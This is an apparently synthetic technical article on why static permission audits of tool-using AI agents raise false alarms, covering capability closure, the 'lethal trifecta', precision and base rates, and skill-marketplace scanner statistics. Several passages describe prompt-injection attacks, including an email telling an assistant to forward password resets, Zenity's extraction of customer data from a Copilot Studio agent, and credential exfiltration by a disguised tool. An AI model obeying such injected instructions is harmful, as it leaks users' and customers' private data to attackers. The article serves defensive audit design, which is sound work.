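# False alarms in structural permission audits of deployed AI agents

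## What a permission audit of an AI agent checks, and what counts as a false alarm

A structural permission audit checks what an AI agent's permissions make possible in combination. The auditor, usually a program, examines which tools the agent can call, what data those tools can access and where they can send data, and it reports combinations that could cause harm. Because the auditor does not run the agent, a company can audit an agent before anyone has used it. However, the audit also reports many combinations that will never cause harm, and somebody has to sort them from the rest.

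An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions outside the model, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a message. The model writes a structured request, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts both a plain lookup and a payment as tool invocations, because both make an outside system act on information. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Those tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software.

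A permission lets an agent use a tool, a data source or a destination, and often takes the form of a credential, such as a token for a mailbox. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which a company gives an agent a fixed set of credentials when configuring it, and the agent holds all of them during every task, whether or not the task needs them. The paper's catalogue for a fictional software company has 15 permissions, including reading customer records, reading email and sending email to outsiders. Skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, can add to its permissions.

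An agent can hold a valid credential without having authority for every use of it. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether policy allows it. For example, a valid mailbox token identifies the agent each time it sends a message, but doesn't show that anyone approved that message.

### What the audit reads and reports

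Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, performs this kind of audit. It searches a computer for the configuration files of known agent applications and finds the installed skills and tool servers (programs that offer tools to an agent). It then starts the servers to fetch the names and descriptions of their tools. Starting them executes commands from the configuration file, so Snyk advises scanning files from unknown sources in a sandbox. The scanner does not run the agent or log the contents or results of tool calls.

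The next step is to work out what the tools could do together. Invariant Labs (2025), Snyk's research division, does this with toxic flow analysis, which builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could call its tools. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data are and whether it could send data out, then scores the sequences that would breach security. An agent may combine its tools in any way at run time, so Invariant Labs argues that an audit has to consider every subset of them, and twenty tools have more than a million subsets.

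Combinations can also span agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a model in which a finance agent that writes to a queue can influence an engineering agent that reads from it. If the two agents' permissions are further apart in the company's hierarchy than a threshold the company sets, the model counts everything the engineering agent may do as part of the finance agent's reach.

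Each finding of the audit, called a flag, describes the configuration. Parisel describes the influence score as "a configuration-risk metric, not evidence of direct data flow". Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, make the same point with an agent that issues refunds. A static check, which is made without running the agent, warns if the agent can reach the refund tool before any step has established that the returned goods arrived. The warning means that the configuration permits a refund for goods that have not arrived, even if the agent has never issued one.

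Monitoring an agent at run time provides different information. In Barke and Murali's example, a monitor follows one actual order, detects that the customer has not yet shipped the goods back, and blocks the refund call. The monitor has access to the real order and amount, but only for runs that take place and only up to the current step. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division between checks before deployment, which can inspect code and configuration but not behaviour, and checks during a run, which can observe and stop live actions. Some products combine the two, and toxic flow analysis can use run-time data where a company collects it.

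### The lethal trifecta

The standard example of a dangerous combination comes from software developer Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent has the trifecta if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The model receives the user's request and everything the agent fetches as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from any others in that text. An attacker who gets text into the model's input can therefore give it instructions, an attack that Willison named prompt injection.

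A full email tool may be enough to expose an agent to attack, since it covers all three parts of the trifecta. The inbox holds private data, strangers can write to it, and the tool can send messages. Willison imagines an email that asks someone's assistant to forward the owner's password-reset emails to an outside address and then delete them. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated attacks of this type by mid-2025. The vendors fixed most of them by blocking the route through which data could be sent out.

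Audits turn the trifecta into a rule. The rule in Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* fires when an agent has a tool that exposes it to untrusted content, a tool that gives it private data, and a "public sink", which is a tool that can get information to the attacker, for instance by messaging an arbitrary phone number. A second rule covers destructive actions and fires when an agent has just an untrusted-content tool and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is broader. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session, and one of the three is the ability to either change the state of a system or communicate externally. An agent that reads mail and customer records and can close accounts, but can't send anything, would pass Willison's trifecta test and fail Meta's.

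Rules of this type check little beyond which permissions occur together. Noyan, who proposes them as one of three layers of defence, calls them "deterministic but coarse".

### A support agent that the audit flags

A customer-support agent might have three tools, which read incoming mail, open customer records and send mail. The audit would find the whole trifecta and flag a possible leak, because a stranger could send mail telling the agent to fetch customer records and mail them back.

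In this company, however, the sending tool has no address field. It accepts a ticket number and a text, and the mail server looks up the address of the ticket's owner, whom the company has verified as a customer. No instruction can make the tool send to anyone else. The audit used only the tool's name and description, which mention none of this, and such an analysis defaults to the worst case when a fact is missing.

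That restriction does not rule out an attack, because a customer can be an attacker too. In July 2025, the security firm Zenity Labs reported on its replica of an agent that McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for creating agents. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) recounts that Zenity emailed the replica a prompt injection and could get it to reply with customer data. A tool that can only reply would not have prevented this, since the attacker was the sender. Verifying the sender would have helped only against attackers who were not customers. SecurityWeek reported that more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents engage with the internet.

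So whether the flag on the support agent is false depends on a fact about another tool, namely whose records the agent can open.

### Three things people call a false alarm

Teams call a flag a false alarm when the path cannot occur, when the path can occur but the company has authorised it, or when the weakness is real but the team judges it not worth fixing. The audit can print the same flag for the support agent in all three cases.

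If the record tool opens only the record of the ticket's owner, and the server behind it enforces that limit, the worst an injected email can do is make the agent send customers their own data. No sequence of calls can send one customer's record to another person, so the flag is wrong. The audit's description of the system should be corrected to show that the sending tool cannot reach an arbitrary recipient and that the record tool covers one customer at a time. Software outside the model must enforce both limits. An instruction in the agent's prompt to write only to the ticket's owner would not justify the correction because, as Willison argues, nobody can be confident that a model will obey such an instruction every time. The flag would become correct again if a developer later added an address field to the sending tool, so the correction holds only as long as the tools stay unchanged.

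Suppose the company also lets the agent send names and addresses to a courier who collects faulty goods. The audit correctly flags that mail from outsiders can cause private data to leave the company, but the company intends this. It should therefore answer the flag with a recorded authorisation that names the data, the recipient and the person who approved the arrangement, rather than deny that the path exists. Parisel's model keeps its list of permitted agent pairs separate from the graph of what is possible, so an approval removes nothing from the graph. Nor does an approval switch off the model's other tests, such as its limit on how much authority one agent may accumulate. The approval should cover only what the purpose requires. If the tool that informs the courier can also attach a customer's payment history, the flag still stands for that data.

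In a third version of the company, the record tool opens any record by customer number. A verified customer could write in, inject instructions and receive another customer's record in the reply. The audit's flag is correct, and Zenity's demonstration suggests that the attack is practical. The team may still accept the risk, perhaps because the records hold only a name and a delivery status, and the supplier of the record system offers no narrower permission. Someone with the authority to accept the risk has to weigh cost against harm, and the decision needs review if the records start to hold bank details. Recording the flag as a "false positive" would misstate what the system allows.

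Audit tools do not always distinguish between an impossible path, an authorised one and an accepted weakness. Invariant Labs' reference describes a single whitelist status, which shows a tool in green even if the scanner detects issues, so all three cases would look the same.

### Measuring the errors

"False positives" can refer to several different rates that are easy to confuse. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) gives actual counts for an analyzer that reads agents' tool code and configuration. The analyzer was run on 22 samples in which experts had marked 42 faults.

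| | Real fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 2 | not counted |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 46, or 87%. Recall is the share of real faults that the analyzer flags, here 40 of 42, or 95%. An analyzer can improve one by giving up some of the other. On the same samples, Semgrep, a general-purpose code analyzer, raised no false flags but found only 10 of the 42 faults, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 24%.

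The 87% figure is probably too high for permission audits. All six false flags came from rules that read configuration, the part of the analyzer closest to a permission audit. The analyzer found all 10 of the configuration faults among the 42, so 10 of its 16 configuration flags were correct, or about 63%. With so few flags, a few cases either way would change that percentage considerably.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that get flagged. It can't be calculated from Zhang and colleagues' counts, because nobody counted the harmless places that the analyzer rightly passed over, which leaves the lower right cell empty. It can be calculated from tests of run-time checks, because the testers feed in a known number of harmless cases. Nian and colleagues tested a gate that inspects each tool call before it executes, and it wrongly stopped or held up six of 500 harmless calls,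 or 1.2%. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that one configuration of its run-time audit flagged 21.1% of harmless tasks and blocked 7.9%. The difference between the two results is smaller than it looks, because the first counts calls and the second counts whole tasks. At 1.2% per call, a task of ten calls would have about an 11% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent.

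A low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision. If those 500 harmless calls were joined by one harmful call and the gate caught it, the gate would have raised seven flags, only one of them correct, for a precision of 14%.

Google limits wrong warnings from its own code analyzers, and it counts them by how developers respond. A warning is an effective false positive if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. A correct warning therefore counts as one if the developer misunderstands it or finds it too trivial to act on, while an incorrect warning that prompts the developer to improve the code does not. By this measure, the flag on the support agent's accepted weakness is an effective false positive, even though it is correct and raises the audit's precision. The flag on the leak path that cannot occur is wrong, but it is not an effective false positive if the company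 responds by dropping a permission the agent never needed.

The courier arrangement is harder to score because a flag on it is correct as a report that private data can leave the company but wrong as a report of a policy breach. Two graders could agree on every fact and still give the same audit different precision, so a precision figure for a permission audit means little unless the graders state how they treated authorised paths.

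## Why structural audits flag more than can happen

A structural audit works out everything an agent's permissions could lead to and compares the result with a list of outcomes the company forbids. The calculation can be exact, but the facts and rules the auditor feeds into it often describe the agent's tools as more powerful than they are, and most false alarms come from this.

### Capability closure

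Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the calculation in a form short enough to do by hand and calls it capability closure. A capability here is anything the system can do or obtain, such as reading mail or having customer data in the model's input. A rule has a set of conditions and a set of results, and it fires when the system has every one of the conditions. The auditor starts from the granted capabilities, A, and applies the rules in rounds:

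- C₀ = A
- Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the results of every rule whose conditions are all in Cᵢ

The rounds end when one adds nothing, which must happen because the list of capabilities is finite. The resulting set is the closure of A, written cl(A). If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, the agent passes when cl(A) ∩ F = ∅, meaning that the closure contains no forbidden capability.

A program can do this quickly by giving each rule a counter of unmet conditions. Whenever the system gains a capability, the program subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it, and a rule fires when its counter reaches zero. The running time grows in proportion to the number of capabilities plus the total length of the rules.

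The support agent from the previous section starts with three capabilities: reading incoming mail, opening customer records and sending mail. An auditor might write three rules for it. Under the mail rule, reading incoming mail puts strangers' instructions into the model's input. Under the record rule, opening records puts customer data into the input. Under the leak rule, if the input contains both strangers' instructions and customer data and the agent can send mail, a stranger receives customer data, which is the forbidden result.

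| Round | Rules that fire | Capabilities added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mail rule, record rule | strangers' instructions in the input, customer data in the input |
| 2 | leak rule | a stranger receives customer data |
| 3 | none | none |

The closure contains a forbidden capability, so the audit flags the agent. Without the record tool, the calculation would have stopped after adding the strangers' instructions, and the agent would have passed.

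Spera proves that a sequence of rule firings leading to a capability exists exactly when the closure contains that capability, so the algorithm reports only capabilities that its rules permit. If the flag on the support agent is false because its sending tool has no address field, the leak rule is at fault because it treats every sending tool as able to reach a stranger. An auditor could change the rule's condition to "send mail to an address of the agent's choice". The same algorithm would then pass this agent, which cannot choose an address.

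Loose rules can make most of an audit's flags false. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) models a telecom company's customer service with 12 capabilities and six rules. Under these rules, an agent that can classify a customer's request can read bills, and if it can also look up the customer, it can read payment details. An agent that can read both can also export account data in bulk, which the company forbids. The paper rates its billing, service and payment agents as safe when each works alone. But all three can classify requests and look up customers, so two rounds of applying the published rules give each of them bulk export. An audit that applied the rules as written would flag all three. Most of the flags would probably be false, since being able to read one customer's bills and payment details does not by itself let an agent export everyone's.

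### Agents that are safe alone and unsafe together

Spera's main theorem is that two agents can each pass the audit and still fail it together. The proof uses three capabilities and one rule, under which u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f but neither does alone. An agent with only u₁ has the closure {u₁}, and an agent with only u₂ has the closure {u₂}, so both are safe. Together they have the closure {u₁, u₂, f}. This cannot happen if every rule has a single condition, because then every capability the pair can reach is already reachable by one of the two alone.

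Suppose a company, trying to be careful, splits the support agent in two. A mail agent reads and sends mail, and a records agent opens customer records and answers the mail agent's questions. The mail agent has no customer data of its own, and the records agent doesn't read strangers' mail or send any. A reviewer who examined each agent separately would approve both, but together they satisfy every condition of the leak rule.

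Tools within a single agent can combine in the same way. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two short functions, neither of which looks dangerous on its own. One fetches news and keeps its access token in memory that the agent's tools share. The other saves the user's preferences by sending all of that memory to a preferences server, so the server also receives a token it never needed.

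The theorem is the best argument for auditing combinations, since checking single permissions, however carefully, would not find these cases. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades as privilege escalation. In the paper's sample of 900 recorded tool sequences from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. For one benchmark, a program inferred these dependencies, and two people who labelled a tenth of the sequences by hand agreed with each other fairly well. The figure covers harmless steps too, such as comparing travel prices after searching for both flights and hotels, so it doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

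Pooling two agents' capabilities can also produce false alarms. If the mail agent had no way to contact the records agent, the pooled set would describe a system that does not exist. Parisel avoids this by linking two agents only if they share a resource or can communicate. The model is still conservative by design. It treats every communication channel as two-way, because the answer to a delegated task can carry instructions back. It also joins links into chains. If one agent writes to a queue that a second reads, and the second writes to another queue that a third reads, the model treats the first as able to influence the third, even though the second may never copy anything from one queue to the other.

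### From forbidden outcomes to paths and pairs

A closure shows that a leak is possible, but whoever fixes the agent also needs to know which tools would be involved. Toxic flow analysis identifies these tools because it scores individual sequences of tool calls. Neither Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) nor the original announcement gives the scoring formula, so a team cannot tell from them how much a score reflects an attack's likelihood and how much its severity.

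Invariant Labs points out that the attack that a data-leak flag warns about can start while the agent is doing an unrelated task for its user. It cites a case in which a malicious GitHub issue made an agent leak sensitive data from a repository it could access. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* says that support tickets work equally well for attackers, and that an agent is exposed even if the company had a legitimate reason for adding each tool.

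In *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), the agent requests permission for each tool call instead of holding all its permissions all the time. A gate outside the model issues a short-lived token if the company's policy allows the call. The policy can also forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together in one session. Before deployment, an analyzer uses this policy to work out which permissions the agent could hold at the same time. It lists the permitted and prohibited pairs, finds the largest set the agent could hold at once, and reports any case in which the agent could have both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at the same time.

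Suresh and Gao's customer-service policy has eight permissions, which form 28 pairs. The analyzer found that the policy prohibits six of these pairs and never lets the agent have access to sensitive data and outside communication at the same time. It also found that the policy mistakenly prevented the agent from ever obtaining permission to delete a customer, because the rule on what it must already hold conflicted with the rule on what it must not hold.

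An analysis of this kind does not raise false alarms about combinations the gate would block, but it is coarse in other ways. Its test for leaks checks for only two parts of the lethal trifecta, sensitive data and a way to send data out, so it could flag an agent that never reads anything a stranger wrote. AGENTCAP also converts a ban on holding three groups of permissions together into a ban on each pair. A company that wanted to forbid only the full trifecta would therefore also forbid an agent that reads strangers' mail and customer records but can't send anything.

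### What a soundness theorem promises

Some audits come with a proof that they catch every problem of the kind they check for. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, gives such a proof for SkillFortify, a program that checks whether a skill stays within the permissions it declares. SkillFortify distinguishes eight types of resource, including files, the network and the command line, and four levels of access to each (none, read, write and admin).

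SkillFortify infers a skill's access from its text and code. It counts a web address as read access to the network, a command that sends data to a website as write access to the network, and a shell command as write access to the command line. It then reports a violation for each resource where the inferred access level is higher than the declared one.

The theorem says that if SkillFortify reports no violations, no run of the skill will ever exceed its declared access. The proof joins two inequalities, which hold for every resource:

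actual access ≤ inferred access ≤ declared access

The inequality on the left holds because each inference rule assigns the highest level that the matching operations could need. The program checks the inequality on the right.

The theorem does not guarantee that a reported violation is real. Suppose a skill that formats dates declares no network access, but its instructions link to a documentation page. SkillFortify would infer read access to the network from the link and report a violation, even if the skill never opens a connection. The actual access is "none", the inferred access is "read", and the left-hand inequality still holds. An audit that flagged every skill would also be sound, since it would never wrongly pass one. Bhardwaj describes the analysis as "sound but not complete", meaning that it can flag skills that are safe.

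The guarantee also covers only the behaviour that the inference rules model. Bhardwaj lists as a limitation that the rules may miss a web address that a skill assembles while running. On the paper's own benchmark, SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills but missed 20 of 270 malicious ones, so a sound analysis may in practice raise few false alarms and still miss attacks.

In theory, no audit can be both sound and free of false alarms for all agents. *SoK (2025)*, a paper on trust and authorisation in agents, proves that no static verifier can decide, for an arbitrary agent, whether it will always stay within a given set of permissions. The proof uses an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program. A perfect verifier for such agents could also determine whether any program ever finishes, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve it. This limit matters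 less for most companies because their audits only work out what a finite list of permissions could lead to under fixed rules. A computer can always do that, and the companies accept that the result includes more than the agent would do.

### Where the excess comes from

The largest simplification is to assume that any tool may follow any other. In ordinary software, the code determines which component calls which, so a static analyzer can rule out sequences the code does not contain. Santra and colleagues point out that an agent's model chooses the tools, their order and their arguments at runtime. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) therefore separates a skill's scripts from the model that uses them. A program can work out the limits of what a script could do, but not of what the model might choose, so Metere treats the model as an adversary that may attempt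 any call.

This is a fair assumption for an agent under prompt injection, since an attacker may be choosing the calls. It goes too far when software outside the language model fixes their order. Suppose the support company handles each ticket in two sessions. In the first, the language model reads the customer's mail and picks a category from a list of ten. In the second, it receives only the category and the ticket number, opens the record and sends a reply. If the records contain no text written by outsiders, an attacker's instructions cannot reach the session that handles customer data. A closure over all the permissions would still find the leak, because Spera's model never removes a capability once it is gained and has no way to represent clearing the language model's input between sessions.

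Audits also tend to ignore limits on arguments, the values that the agent passes to a tool. The sending tool with no address field is one example, and AGENTCAP's banking policy is another. The policy lets an agent send money only once per token, within 30 seconds, and only to a recipient that appears in trusted information such as the user's own request. The gate enforces these limits during a run, but the analysis before deployment covers which permissions the agent can hold together. It therefore does not distinguish a tool whose recipient the gate checks on every call from one that can pay or write to anybody.

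In many audits, the auditor has to guess what a tool does from its description. Santra and colleagues cite studies in which the description didn't match the code in 10% to 13% of cases. A mismatch can hide a risk, as in their example of a weather tool that also reads a credentials file and sends it to an outsider. It can also cause a false alarm, as with the support agent's sending tool.

Reading the code instead removes much of this guesswork, but an auditor still has to decide how to treat unclear cases. ACaM, the analyzer that Santra and colleagues built, handles these cautiously. It uses a language model to help rate how sensitive each piece of data is, but the model can only raise the ratings that fixed rules give. ACaM treats a stored setting as secret if its name looks like a credential, so a dummy value named "test token" would probably count as secret. It classifies code it cannot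 resolve as unknown rather than safe.

Knowing more about the code can even increase the number of false alarms. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested a system that vets tools before an agent may use them, and the test included eight harmless tools. At two shallower levels of vetting, the version based on logical rules restricted all eight but rejected none. At a deeper level, which added evidence from static analysis, it rejected two. One was an administrative tool that, as the analysis correctly found, could start other programs, run code and capture the screen.

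Human approval is usually missing from the model as well. Metere's scheme requires a person to approve any irreversible call by an unverified skill, but this happens at a gate during the run. Metere's static methods try to prove a property that counts every capability the agent requests, including requests that the gate denies or a person rejects. Counting these makes sense for detecting a skill that asks for more than it declared, but the result doesn't reflect the company's approval step. Similarly, Invariant Labs' rule for destructive actions counts a deletion tool as destructive even if it always asks its user for confirmation.

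A flag that ignores approval can still identify a real path, because a person can approve a harmful action by mistake, but it overstates how likely that path is. Parisel even treats some approval arrangements as risks. If an agent can influence the agent that approves its access, the model flags possible manipulation of the decision.

### How flags multiply

An attack needs one tool of each kind, so the number of possible attacks is the product of the three tool counts. Suppose the support agent grows to four private sources, three untrusted inputs and five outbound tools. Any choice of one from each group satisfies the leak rule, so these 12 tools form 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 triples. Adding another outbound tool would create 12 more triples, adding a private source would create 15, and adding an untrusted input would create 20.

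Snyk makes the same point about an attack on a coding agent that could read Jira tickets, local files and the web. In other versions of the same flow, the attacker's instructions could arrive in a code change on GitHub instead of a ticket, or the private data could come from a database instead of a file.

Audits can count these combinations in different ways. An audit that lists sequences rather than sets might report 120 flows for the 12 tools, since private data can enter the model's input either before or after the attacker's instructions. An audit that reports only once per agent would raise a single flag. That is easier to read, but the flag would remain until the company removed all four private sources, all three untrusted inputs or all five outbound tools. The count also changes when one tool has several roles, as a full email tool does, because some triples then contain only one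 or two different tools.

Triples that share a tool are not independent, so errors come in groups. If one of the five outbound tools can reply only to the ticket's owner and the record tools open only that owner's records, all 12 triples that use it may be false for the same reason. If those 12 were false and the other 48 correct, the audit's precision would be 80% when counted by triples, although the auditor had misjudged only one of 12 tools. Correcting that tool's description would remove all 12 false flags.

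### Why adding permissions never clears a flag

In a closure model, giving an agent another permission can create new flags but never remove an old one. Suppose A is the agent's original permissions and B is a larger set that includes A. Any rule that fires from A also fires from B, because B meets the same conditions. So cl(A) is contained in cl(B), and any forbidden capability in cl(A) is also in cl(B).

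Structural audits flag more than can happen because their rules can require that the agent has a capability but never that it lacks one. Spera (2026) proves in *Capability Safety as Datalog* that capability closure is equivalent to the simplest if-then rules of Datalog, a language for querying databases. These rules cannot express "customer data can leak unless a supervisor approves," because that needs a negative condition. The auditor uses negation only at the end, to check that the closure contains nothing forbidden.

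The support company might try to clear its flag by giving the agent two more tools, one that blanks out personal data and one that asks a supervisor for approval. The closure would grow, but it would still contain the leak. The flag should stay, because nothing forces the agent to call either tool and an attacker could instruct it not to. If the mail server itself blanked out personal data in every message, the risk would fall. Because that would change what the sending tool can do, the auditor would have to record it by narrowing the tool's capability or rewriting the leak rule.

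The same holds for groups of agents. Parisel proves that if a set of agents contains a dangerous combination, any larger set that includes those agents contains it too. Lowering the threshold at which the model counts one agent as influencing another cannot remove the finding either. In AGENTCAP, a company removes a dangerous pair by adding a prohibition, which reduces what the agent may hold.

A company therefore needs a new check when an agent joins a group but not when one leaves, and Spera's customer-service paper proposes auditing this way. Skipping the check is safe only if the rules stay the same. If the company switched off the filter on its mail server, the agent would have no more permissions than before, but its sending tool could again send customer data. The auditor would have to restore the original leak rule and run the closure again.

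## How many flags audits of agents and their skills raise

Most published flag counts come from scans of skills in public marketplaces, before a user adds them to an agent. The scanners check for malicious instructions as well as excessive permissions, without information about the agent that will use a skill or the policies of the company running that agent. The counts show how much these scanners flag and how often they agree with each other, but not the precision of an audit of one company's agents, which depends heavily on how rare real risks are among those agents.

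### How far scanners of the same skills disagree

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces: ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. They compared the scan results that ClawHub and Skills.sh display with those of two scanners they ran themselves: an open-source scanner from Cisco and a 25-item questionnaire that the language model GPT-5.3 filled in for each skill. The table gives the share of skills each scanner failed.

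| Scanner | ClawHub | Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | not used |
| GPT-5.3 questionnaire | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | not used |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Agent Trust Hub | not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | not used | 3.8% |

Some of the difference between the marketplaces may be real. About 44% of ClawHub's skills contain scripts, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere, and scripts give a scanner more to flag. But scanners' results also differ widely within each marketplace. On ClawHub, OpenClaw's scanner failed skills at two and a half times the rate that Cisco's did.

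Of the 27,111 skills that all five Skills.sh scanners had analysed, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, or 31%. Exactly one scanner flagged 6,032 of these, two flagged 1,629, three flagged 540 and four flagged 168. All five flagged only 33 skills, or 0.12% of the 27,111.

A flag that only one scanner raises isn't necessarily false, since scanners may check for different faults. Some also flag much more than others. The GPT-5.3 questionnaire flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, while Cisco's scanner flagged 10% of the skills that the questionnaire flagged, so the questionnaire flagged about three times as many skills.

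The flag rate also depends on whether an audit counts skills or the repositories (project folders) that hold them. On Skills.sh, scanners flagged 19.3% of 62,219 skills, but 45.9% of the 8,451 repositories contained at least one flagged skill. If each skill independently had a 19.3% chance of a flag, a repository with three skills would have a 47% chance of containing a flagged one. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installs, the share rose to 61.4%, although skills with that many installs had a slightly lower flag rate than average. Similarly, a company will report a higher rate if it counts agents with at least one flagged tool rather than the flagged tools themselves.

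### Why a matching repository does not prove a skill harmless

Scanners usually examine a skill on its own. But a skill that runs commands on remote servers looks less suspicious in the repository of a deployment tool whose documentation describes those commands. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore re-examined skills that two scanners had already flagged, this time along with their repositories. They included a skill only if Cisco's scanner rated the problem as high or critical and the questionnaire gave a risk score above three out of five, which left 8,153 skill-repository pairs. They drew 3,000 at random and could download 2,887.

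A language model then assessed how well each repository's subject, code and documentation fitted the skill, and whether the repository looked malicious. The repository looked malicious without being a security tool in only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%). The paper presents this as strong evidence that many of the original flags were false. The result is good evidence that few of the repositories were openly malicious, but it does not show that the other 99.5% of flags were wrong.

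For each repository, the language model received at most 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the project's introduction, plus up to three other files of 100 lines each. A harmful script could easily lie outside those lines. About a third of the repositories contained no code to compare. The repository's subject matched the skill at least moderately in 72% of pairs, but its code did in only 38.5%.

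Reading more of the repository would not solve the whole problem, because an attacker who publishes a skill usually writes the repository as well. A skill that steals passwords could come with accurate documentation and a working program on the same subject. Copying a skill into a more convincing project can also raise its score. Among 354 skills that appeared in several repositories, the best and worst scores for how well a skill fit the code typically differed by 15 points on a 100-point scale.

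Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to GitHub instead of distributing their own copies of skills. If a developer renames a GitHub account, an attacker can sometimes register the old name, recreate the repository and supply different content through the old link. Inspecting the original repository would reveal nothing wrong. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories open to this attack. Users had downloaded one of those skills 2,032 times.

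Two researchers also checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories benign. If 15% of repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain none about one time in 20.

A more basic objection for a permission audit is that a mail skill can fit perfectly in a well-documented mail project and still complete the lethal trifecta when a company installs it on an agent that reads customer records. The fit gives some reassurance about the skill author's intentions, but the flag concerns what an outsider could make the agent do.

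### Permission flags on skills that a marketplace considers clean

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, using three scanners' results for 67,453 skills collected from the ClawHub marketplace on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, flagged 7.7% of the skills. A static analyzer that searches for dangerous patterns in code and text flagged 6.6%. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that examines a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, flagged 48.7%.

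At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69%. Different flag rates do not fully explain the low overlap. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.082 for every pair of scanners.

The scanners' results differ because they examine different things. Malware is mostly in bundled files, which antivirus programs scan, while excessive authority is more likely to appear in a skill's instructions. ClawHub combines the scanners' results with other information, such as a skill's origin, into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of the 25,504 skills judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%.

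SkillSpector is the closest of the three to a permission audit. Its most common category concerned least privilege, the principle that software should hold no more authority than its job requires. It flagged 9,641 skills in this category, of which 4,593, or 48%, had a clean verdict. Among skills flagged for possible data exfiltration, 55% had a clean verdict. One clean skill received SkillSpector's top risk score of 100 for copying a user's meeting notes to local files with the user's existing login, although this was the skill's purpose and it did so openly. Similarly, the flag on the support agent's courier arrangement correctly identified a data flow that the company wanted.

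The 48% is not a false alarm rate, because it compares one automated judgment with another. GPT-5.5 issued nearly all the verdicts, and its input included the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues explicitly decline to treat the verdicts as ground truth.

Their figures also show how quickly a flag rate can go out of date. VirusTotal had failed 36.2% of the ClawHub skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' earlier collection, but in May it flagged 8.0% of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result. The marketplace had grown about fourfold in the meantime, and the two teams may have counted failures differently.

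### Permission rules barely separate needed from unneeded

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested permission rules more directly. They collected 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Each configuration lists an agent's capabilities, and they labelled the ones that the agent's task or role did not need. An auditor had to identify these unneeded capabilities without seeing the agent run.

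| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every capability | 43.0% | 100% |
| Flag risky permissions | 41.8% | 56.4% |
| Five rules combined | 51.1% | 91.0% |
| Language model | 59.4% | 83.9% |
| Flag privilege escalation only | 81.1% | 1.0% |

The rule for risky permissions had slightly lower precision than flagging everything, though the difference is within the margin of error. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 59% of the capabilities that agents needed and 56% of those they did not need. The rule identified powerful permissions, but agents often need these to do their work. For example, the support agent has to send mail, and a rule that flags sending will flag it whether or not the agent has a reason to do so.

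Combining five rules helped a little, but the combination still flagged about two-thirds of the needed capabilities. The narrow rule for privilege escalation was usually right when it flagged something, but it caught only one in a hundred of the excess capabilities.

The labels are imperfect. For three of the six sources, a capability was labeled excess only if two language models agreed it was unnecessary. In another source, the needed capability always came first in the list, so a rule that used only the order got every answer right. The published scores imply that the share of excess capabilities was about 8% for templates from the automation product n8n and 24% for agents built with CrewAI, compared with 43% overall. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reran this part of the benchmark and reproduced its output exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the labels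 are correct.

### Calculating precision from the base rate

Precision depends on the recall r, the false positive rate f and the base rate b, which is the share of audited cases that carry a real risk. Among N cases, bN carry a real risk and the audit correctly flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it wrongly flags f(1 − b)N. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the formula:

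precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

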